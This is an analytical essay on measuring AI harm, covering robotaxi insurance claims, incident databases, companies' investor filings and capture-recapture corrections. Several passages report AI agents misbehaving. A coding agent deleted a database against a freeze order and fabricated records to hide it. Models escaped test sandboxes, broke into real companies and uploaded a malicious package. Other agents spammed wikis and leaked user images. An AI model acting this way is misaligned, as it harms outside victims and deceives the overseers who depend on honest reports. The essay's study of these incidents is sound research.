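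The follow-up study in December 2024 covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, much more than the first. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have been expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, so these were reductions of 88% and 92%. The researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, with features such as automatic emergency braking, and found similar reductions of 86% and 90%.

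Waymo had only two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected of human drivers. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so even at the top of the interval, Waymo's injury claim rate is 28% of the human baseline, or 72% below it. Waymo had nine property claims, compared with 78 expected. The interval for that count runs from 4.1 to 17.1, or 5% to 22% of the expected number.

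That calculation treats the baseline as exact and the two injury claims as final, although both claims were still open. An open claim can close without payment, which would lower the count, while late claims can only raise it. The 2024 result would lose its statistical significance if about 15 more injury claims came from the same miles, which would bring the interval up to 26, or if the baseline were 3.6 times too high. A modest delay in filing could have made the 2023 injury result statistically insignificant, but not the 2024 result.

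No newer edition of the claims comparison seems to have appeared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 paper on automated driving, still cites Di Lillo's 2024 work for claims. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to company figures collected in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). If the 2024 rates had held, those miles would have produced about 16 injury claims, compared with about 205 for human drivers over the same distance. The interval for Waymo's injury claim rate would then narrow from 1–28% of the human rate to about 4–13%. Most of the claim records needed to check this must already exist.

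### How an actuary would treat two claims

An actuary pricing a policy would give two claims almost no weight. The traditional American standard for relying entirely on a policyholder's own record, called full credibility, is 1,082 claims. It comes from asking for a 90% chance that the observed count lies within 5% of the expected count. A Poisson count with mean n has a standard deviation of √n, and a roughly normal count falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Therefore

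1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

With fewer claims, the actuary blends the policyholder's own rate with a rate from elsewhere:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × other rate, where Z = √(claims ÷ 1,082)

For Waymo's two injury claims, Z is 0.043. If the other rate is that of human drivers, about 1.03 claims per million miles, the blended estimate is 0.99. This is only 4% below the human rate, while the confidence interval rules out any reduction smaller than 72%.

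The two calculations serve different purposes. An insurer needs a precise rate because it can lose money if its price is off by a few per cent. Testing whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers takes far less precision when the gap is this wide. The square-root rule also works poorly for very safe drivers, because it gives their record less weight the fewer claims they have. At the 2024 rate, Waymo would have to drive about 13.7 billion miles to reach 1,082 injury claims.

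Jang applies a more refined method, the Bühlmann–Straub formula:

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

w is a city's exposure, and K is the ratio of the random variation within cities to the real differences between them. If cities differ a lot, K is small and each city's own record counts for more. The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Z ranges from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. Phoenix, where Waymo has driven most, had 2.90 crashes per million miles against 5.59 overall. Its blended estimate is 4.37, with more than half the weight on the overall rate.

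These are crashes of any severity, regardless of fault, and they are more than ten times as common as liability claims. Using only claims would presumably make the weights even lower.

Software updates also make claim rates harder to interpret. An insurer can combine several years of claims for human drivers because they change slowly as a group, but a new release of driving software can change the risk overnight. Jang treats Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 systems as different risks, so a claim rate over 25 million miles is an average over several systems, some of which are no longer in use. Researchers can't separate these systems using the public data, because about 99% of the 648 crash reports have the same version label.

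Moving to a new city adds more uncertainty. Before any local driving, Jang's model forecasts a crash rate for Miami of between 0.045 and 11.3 per million miles, a 250-fold range. Its central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are about 1 crash per million miles, far below the actual rate in any of the four cities, apparently because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in nearly all the crashes. The central estimates don't look usable as forecasts, but the wide range is a good reason not to assume that a good record in Phoenix will carry over to Miami.

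### Waymo's part in the studies, and what independent data add

The 2023 study had six authors, three from Waymo and three from Swiss Re. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage data, Swiss Re supplied the data on human drivers, and outsiders can see only totals. Swiss Re's participation adds some credibility, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk in setting prices. But underestimating a risk in a paper does not itself lose a reinsurer money, and Swiss Re may also want Waymo's business.

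There is no sign that anybody manipulated the counts, though two other effects could distort them. Waymo's cars record every crash from many angles, so the company can defeat false or exaggerated claims that would probably succeed against a human driver. That lowers the number of paid claims without preventing any injuries. But a rich company also attracts claims that nobody would bother to bring against a private driver. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

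Liability claims also count only harm for which the insured may be at least partly responsible. If a speeding driver runs a red light and kills a robotaxi passenger, the death may not appear in Waymo's liability claims. Leaving it out is reasonable for an analyst estimating how much harm the AI causes, but a passenger deciding whether to ride would want it included. Adjusters can also misjudge responsibility. They usually blame the driver behind in a rear-end collision, so a robotaxi that often brakes for no reason could injure people without producing many claims against its operator.

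An insurance-funded study provides a partial check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used federal crash reports instead of claims. They read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same places. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

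Odd braking does not seem to get Waymo's cars hit more often than human drivers' cars. Waymo avoids its own mistakes much better than it avoids other people's, and liability claims mostly leave out crashes caused by other people. This helps explain why the reduction in claims was larger than the reduction in crashes.

The evidence is still limited in size. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) bases its comparison on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The mileage came from Waymo, which provides it voluntarily. Other companies don't provide theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

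The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, has claims data on driver-assistance systems that are independent of any carmaker. The data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, and the institute uses them to compare cars of the same model with and without a feature. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer property damage liability claims than those without, and BMW and Mini vehicles had 13% fewer. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, was associated with a larger reduction of 25% for the BMWs and Minis but no change for the Nissans. Partial automation, which also keeps the car centred in its lane, was associated with no further significant reduction for either group. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026)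 reports that a newer study by the institute, announced in March 2026, again found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars whose only such feature was automatic braking.

With this many claims, analysts can detect an effect of 8%, which the Waymo studies could not. But the claim files don't show whether the system was on at the time. If drivers use partial automation for a tenth of their miles and it halves the claims in those miles, total claims would fall by only 5%, which an analyst could easily miss. Finding no reduction is therefore stronger evidence against a large overall benefit than against a large benefit while the system is on.

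The same research shows that a comparison can easily credit the AI with the effect of something else. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for the same Nissans. Compared with cars that had no crash-avoidance features, those with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with everything except lane centring had 54% fewer. But the apparent extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The differences between the cars were greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

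Vehicle data can show which system was driving. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began charging about 50% less per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires the driver to supervise, is in control. Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026) reports that data from Tesla let the insurer distinguish miles driven with the software from miles driven without it. Lemonade's co-founder Shai Wininger said the software made driving about twice as safe but gave no details of Tesla's data, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*. Without claim counts, outsiders can't tell how much of the discount reflects evidence and how much is meant to attract customers. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and may use it mostly on easy roads.

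As software takes over more of the driving, losses may shift from car insurance to other kinds of policy. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* expects British victims to keep claiming from the motor insurer first, even when they suspect a software fault. The insurer would then use vehicle logs to try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Actuarial Review's *autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road* cites an earlier actuarial warning about losses moving away from personal car insurance. If they move to manufacturers' product liability policies, car insurance claims could fall while the number of crashes stays the same, so an analyst would have to track losses across both kinds of policy. Tracking losses across policies is already the main difficulty in using claims to estimate harm from chatbots and agents.

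### Why chatbots and agents have no claim rate

Insurers that cover software companies or law firms may not know how much of the work AI agents do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" coverage, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Most of this exposure is in cyber insurance, general liability, professional liability for technology firms, and liability cover for company directors. The 90% figure is hard to check, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit if businesses wanted separate AI cover. Even so, losses caused by AI agents could easily go unnoticed under policies that don't mention AI.

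A coding agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the damage. If a business with cyber insurance claimed for a loss like that, the adjuster might file it under data loss or system failure, so an analyst would have to reread the files to count AI claims. The denominator for a harm rate is also missing. Insurers often set premiums by a company's revenue or number of employees, neither of which shows how many tasks the company gave to agents. Trout and colleagues suggest that premiums should also depend on AI usage, which would give insurers a reason to measure it.

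Insurers have begun to exclude AI from existing policies, partly because lawsuits are increasing. US consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. Exclusions make commercial sense because insurers never charged for these risks, but they distort any count of claims. If a cyber insurer adds an AI exclusion when its customers renew, its paid AI claims will fall towards zero even if AI agents cause just as much harm. The people harmed can still sue, but the insured company then has to pay out of its own funds.

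Exclusions may also change how adjusters label losses. Under silent coverage, nobody gains much by showing that an AI caused the damage. Once the policy excludes AI, the insurer can refuse to pay if it shows that an AI caused the loss, and the customer has an incentive to blame something else. Rejected claims could then become a better source on AI losses than paid ones, although insurers rarely publish either.

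Even well-labelled claims would take too long to mature. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times, a 64-fold increase, in the two years an injury claim might take to settle. By the time the claims against one generation of agents have closed, businesses will be using very different agents for different work. A chatbot that answered customers' questions one year may be placing orders and moving money the next, whereas Waymo's software, though it also changes, still carries people along city streets. The chain ladder also fails here because last year's claims are a poor guide to how this year's will develop.

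Many harms from AI never lead to a legal claim, so even better records of claims would miss them. To bring a claim, a victim has to notice the harm, connect it to a company that may be legally responsible, and think the money is worth the trouble.

| Harm | Who could claim | What is likely to end up in insurers' files |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot invents a refund policy | The passenger | Probably nothing, because the sum is too small |
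| An AI search tool spreads false claims about a business | The business, for lost contracts | Perhaps a liability claim, if the developer's policy covers it |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | The company, on its own policy | Perhaps a cyber claim with no mention of AI |
| A chatbot allegedly contributes to a suicide | The family | A large liability claim that may stay open for years |
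| Police arrest the wrong person after a face-recognition match | The person arrested | A claim against the police, perhaps not the software developer |
| Criminals use a cloned voice to steal savings | The victim, if anyone finds the criminals | Usually nothing about the developer of the voice software |
| A teenager spends months using a chatbot compulsively | The family, though the harm is hard to prove | Usually nothing |

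Even when the law allows a claim, the amount can depend more on the law than on the harm. Air Canada lost little when it had to honour a refund that its chatbot invented in 2022. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some wrongful death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions, partly because the victims were young and the defendants are rich. If courts start to hold developers liable for a kind of harm that nobody could previously claim for, claims will rise even if the harm becomes less common.

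Claims may also arrive all at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Clustered claims don't fit the Poisson model, and a year with few claims is weak evidence that such an event is unlikely. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models to estimate the risk.

The 2026 material includes a count of lawsuits, an estimate of silent coverage and Lemonade's prices, but no figure for AI claims per conversation or per agent task. Trout's firm estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but it used public incident, lawsuit and usage data rather than insurers' losses. Some insurers may have more data than they publish. Private loss data give them an advantage in a new market, so they have little reason to contribute to pooled claims databases.

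Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell policies that cover AI explicitly, and think that large companies could get billions of dollars of cover by 2030. Such policies would let insurers count AI claims separately. If premiums depended on usage, insurers would also have usage data, which could serve as the denominator of a claim rate. That rate would describe only the companies that chose to buy cover, which might be the most careful users of AI or might know their systems are risky and expect to claim.

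## Why recorded harm differs from actual harm

Hardly anyone files an insurance claim over a chatbot, and news databases and complaint offices miss harms for other reasons. Correcting a count requires knowing at what stage harms go unrecorded and what inflates the count.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

The reporting probability is the product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. One of their examples of a harm that probably won't get through is a credit-scoring model that penalises everyone in certain postcodes of a country where people don't speak English. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical way for that harm to drop out at each filter.

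| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring harm could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | Applicants see only their own refusal, not the pattern across the postcode |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that an AI system failed | Applicants blame the bank's policy or their own finances |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and the record survives | The bank replaces the model and deletes the old scores |
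| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | An auditor finds the pattern and the bank keeps the audit private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story, but nobody submits it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors can't identify a particular event |

A harm has to pass all six, so the probabilities multiply:

**reporting probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆**

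Each p is the share of harms that pass one filter, out of those that passed all the earlier ones. If half pass each of the six filters, 0.5⁶ = 1.6% of harms reach the database, or one in 64. Even if a perfect system for finding news articles raised one filter's pass rate from 50% to 100%, the database would still miss 97% of harms.

Multiplying the probabilities also exaggerates the differences between kinds of harm. Suppose a sudden harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and a slow one has a 40% chance. About 26% of the sudden harms reach the database but only 0.4% of the slow ones, so if both are equally common, the database will hold 64 times as many sudden harms as slow ones. An analyst who assumed the average of 60% at every filter would expect 4.7% of all harms to get through, when the true share is 13%. A single reporting probability for "AI harm" is therefore not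 much use, and each kind of harm needs its own.

Mengesha and colleagues judge which harms pass the filters most easily, though they give no numbers. A harm is most likely to be recorded when it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by an AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain loudly. Examples include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias that comes to light only through a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being recorded, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet. Slow and diffuse harms mostly go unrecorded, especially when they affect people who are poor or live in remote places.

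The self-harm estimate puts the number of bad chatbot conversations in 2025 at about 4 million. The AIID has six cases, or 1.5 per million. Much of this gap comes from the scope filter, because most of the bad replies presumably didn't lead to an injury and the AIID normally excludes advice that nobody acted on. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the share of deaths the database misses. But the database is still almost no help in estimating how often chatbots respond badly to people in danger. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and platform data to measure harms this private, as well as harms as common as sexual deepfakes.

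Whether an incident gets recorded can depend on a few people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions (84%). Most of them submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, although some use keyword alerts. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the number of recorded incidents would fall even though actual harm had not.

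### A news database against mandatory reports

This is hard to test because, for most harms, nobody has a complete list to compare a database with. California comes close for self-driving cars, since companies testing there must report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly numbers of vehicle incidents in the AIID and collisions in the DMV's file over 85 months. (They date the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV's file had up to 22 collisions.

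If the AIID caught a steady share of collisions, the two counts would tend to rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.123, where 1 means that two series move in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. With 85 months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so there may be no relationship at all. Shifting the series to allow for late news raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at two months, which was still not statistically significant.

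However, a record this sparse would not produce a correlation of 1 even if every collision were equally likely to be reported. Suppose collisions average 8 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the AIID picks up a random 7% of them. The expected correlation between monthly collisions and AIID reports is then only about 0.44, because monthly counts of zero, one or two vary mostly by chance. The actual correlation is well below 0.44, but it is closer to 0.44 than to 1.

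Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the level and trend of each count. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put such months in a separate phase that no month in the DMV series received. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

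A third test looked for lasting shifts in the level of each series. It found five in the DMV data and three in the AIID, and two of these fell in the same months in both, February 2021 and November 2024. The other three DMV shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, had no match in the AIID. Abraham and colleagues think these three probably reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The AIID does contain the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to leave the market, but one more entry didn't change the monthly count enough to register as a shift.

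The filters explain only part of the gap, because the two series also cover different vehicles and places. The AIID's vehicle incidents include Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to supervise the software, and some crashes outside California, so a Tesla crash in Texas can add to the AIID's count but not to the DMV's. Later in the paper, Abraham and colleagues removed the Teslas and concentrated on California, but the correlation and the kappa appear to come from the unfiltered series. The results are good evidence that an analyst can't substitute the AIID's vehicle count for the DMV's file, but measuring the share of California's collisions that the AIID misses would take a crash-by-crash match.

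In that later part, the researchers read the AIID's reports instead of counting them, and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and its accident in 2023. They already knew the history, so this is weak evidence that the method works. Still, it seems plausible that the text of a news database is more informative than its totals. Vehicles are also a favourable case, since people usually notice a crash and often know that a computer was driving. Counts of deepfakes or bad chatbot advice probably follow the true numbers even less closely.

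### Victims who did not know

A harm that nobody notices produces no complaint, article or claim, so outside records can't show how many harms go unnoticed. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers searched their own logs and found some of these unnoticed harms.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion, and had reported it publicly the week before.

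The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network to find hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

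In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Over four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third exercise, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

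Anthropic found these intrusions in late July, though the earliest took place in April. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Two is a tiny sample, and even if victims noticed two intrusions out of three, there would be a one in nine chance that both organisations missed theirs. But Anthropic and its testing partner had also missed the intrusions, even though they had the logs.

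The PyPI package differs slightly because its harm was detected but not initially attributed to an AI. PyPI's automatic security checks identified the package as harmful and removed it, but apparently nobody knew that an AI had written and uploaded it until Anthropic told them.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. This is one of the few figures on harm by AI agents with both a numerator and a denominator. It comes from tests in which the task was to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, so the rate doesn't apply to agents doing ordinary work for customers. Four of the six runs also resulted from the same coincidence of names, so they weren't independent and a Poisson interval would be too narrow.

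OpenAI's review is larger and harder to interpret. In late July the company found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and into a few more accounts during other tests. It has since kept a public record of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and no later total seems to have appeared. The number could well rise, because the company is still working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

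The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified may include some that were not broken into. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI started with cases in which its models may have bypassed a security control or made a service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website. The last group includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that agents leave on other people's sites and someone may have to clean up. The total also doesn't show how many recipients had already noticed the activity. OpenAI links this activity to training and testing, so it can't be counted in a harm rate for its released products.

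SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes harm that outsiders found before OpenAI made it public. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. If the wiki had not kept its edit history, the harm might also have gone unrecorded.

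Fortune (2026) reports similar traces elsewhere, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents made those edits between May and July on pages anyone could read, and the story appeared in September.

The largest number from these investigations is the least useful for estimating a harm rate. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. The cases come from real use and from tests, some of which try to provoke bad behaviour. They include failed attempts, and most are not known to have caused harm. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the task was impossible without escaping.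 At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000 flagged cases even if no one was harmed.

"Not known to have caused harm" also doesn't mean "harmless". In early July, Anthropic would have had no known harm to report from its 141,006 runs either. Some flagged cases turn out to have victims. Mills mentions 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online, and those users were unlikely to find out on their own. A flagged case belongs in the numerator once someone has traced what happened to the people or systems involved.

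### What makes counts too high

Publicity can raise the number of reports without any change in the number of harms, as probably happened with the complaints about braking Teslas. Publicity that starts with an incident database can also add entries to that database. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post in which the AIID said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, attributing it to a study. Coverage like this makes victims and reporters more likely to recognise a deepfake and write about it. Contributors can then submit the new articles to the AIID, though nobody knows how many entries arise this way.

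Duplicates can distort a trend even more than a total. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold increase. After they removed repeats and general articles on the subject, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had a different problem. Two of its entries for 2025 described chatbots' failings in general, and counting every harm they mention would bring the year's total to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025.

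Reports of AI agents' actions are especially easy to count in different ways. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its tests, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". Anthropic's review could likewise go into a database as three incidents, six runs, or up to 17 victims if each system that ran the malicious package counts as one.

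AIM, by contrast, can make a count too low by merging separate incidents into one entry. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry that covers breaches at both Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud computing company. Its machine-written summary also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with the breaches unless it means that the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers while they attacked the two companies.

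Some entries attribute to AI harm that would have happened anyway. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that is about 1.3 million people a week. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot said, so a death that follows such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. Records also miss harm that AI did contribute to, since a family that never opens the chat history has no reason to suspect a chatbot.

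Developers that look harder for harm find more of it. If two developers' agents each break into 100 outside systems, a developer that reviews all its logs might find 80 of the intrusions, while one that reviews a twentieth of its logs equally carefully might find 4. The first would then appear 20 times as dangerous. If customers or regulators compare such raw counts, the easiest way for a developer to look safe is to stop searching. Anthropic and OpenAI have published intrusion counts because they searched for intrusions, and a developer that has published no such search can't claim a better record.

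A burst of searching also distorts when harm appears to have happened. The Claude intrusions began in April and the edits to the chemistry wiki in May, but they all became public between late July and September. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reports six more incidents that came to light in mid-September, when OpenAI updated its rules for reporting such behaviour. A chart by publication date would show a sudden wave of AI break-ins in late summer, instead of the earlier start and more gradual rise that event dates would show.

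Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. This seems right for private harms such as bad advice, where missing cases far outnumber duplicates. The assumption is riskier for harms such as deaths in robotaxi crashes, because nearly every one is reported in the news and a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

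### What companies tell investors

Companies often learn of a failure before anyone else does, so they control much of what gets disclosed. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what the press finds also appears in companies' reports to investors. Companies listed in the United States must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. The researchers merged the records in the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 separate incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of these incidents, a company involved had filed reports both beforehand and afterwards.

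Language models sorted the incidents and the passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. In half of the incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845, it disclosed the risk both times. The company first disclosed the risk after the incident in only 99 cases.

Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, compared with 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of the type of risk in the first case but not the second.

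Companies disclosed only 1% of the social harms in advance. They would have disclosed 29% if the risk types were randomly shuffled among each company's incidents within a year, so differences in how much companies write about each risk don't fully explain the low rate. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm gets into filings when it can cost the company money. For example, a student can sue, while a society with weaker news media usually can't. The study has no data on those costs, so this remains a plausible interpretation.

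Companies reported the actual incident in their filings in just 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). The law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors, and one misleading image in Google's search results hardly matters to a company of Alphabet's size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps for the same reason. The 1.7% rate is therefore not evidence that companies conceal incidents, but it does make filings nearly useless for counting harms. The matches between filings and incidents are also loose, since almost half of the valid ones rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

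The study also starts from incidents already in public databases, all of which had passed the six filters, so it can't show how many harms companies know about but the public doesn't. The log reviews suggest there are some, and the companies behind those reviews fall outside the study, which covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator. OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

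Filings are a misleading measure of how harm changes over time. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at about the same time after ChatGPT's release, and they rarely changed more than general wording after an incident.

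## Correcting counts for missing and late reports

A list of recorded harms doesn't show how many are missing from it. Epidemiologists, criminologists and drug regulators have the same problem, and they correct their counts with outside information, such as a second list, a survey or the delays in earlier reports. Each correction depends on an assumption about how reporting works, and for AI that assumption is usually the weak part of the correction.

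### Overlap between lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows roughly what share of all the fish the first catch took. This method, capture–recapture, also works for lists of events. If two lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is

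**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one database holds 200 harms and another holds 150, with 60 in both. The first database has 60 of the second's 150 harms, or 40%. If it also has 40% of all harms, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The two databases hold 290 different harms between them, so 210 are in neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 420 to 580. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases a disease registry has missed, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts it to registries whose diagnoses contain errors.

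The risky step is inferring that the first list contains 40% of all harms because it contains 40% of those on the second list. This is valid only if being on one list doesn't make a harm more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers don't meet this condition. Suppose 5,000 harms occurred and newspapers covered 500 of them. The first database includes 40% of the covered harms, which is 200, and the second includes 30%, which is 150. If the two selections are independent, 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 harms appear on both lists. These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 500. That is the number of harms the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 4,500 because they could not enter either list.

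The estimate can be too low even for harms that newspapers covered, because both databases are more likely to record the prominent ones. Say 100 of the 500 covered harms are prominent. The first database records 80% of these and 30% of the rest, and the second records 70% and 20%. The databases still hold 200 and 150 harms, but now 80 are in both, and the formula gives 375 instead of 500.

The AI incident databases AIID and AIAAIC both work mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. A capture–recapture estimate from any two of these databases would therefore be closer to the number of AI harms reported in the press than to the total number.

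Matching errors, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 45 of the 60 shared entries, N rises from 500 to 667. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases, they told their language model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge loses an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a collection but would inflate a capture–recapture estimate. They also looked for similar records dated within 45 days of each other, but AIM dates an entry by its news report and the AIID dates it by the incident. They could therefore miss a match if the press covered the event late, unless both entries cited the same article.

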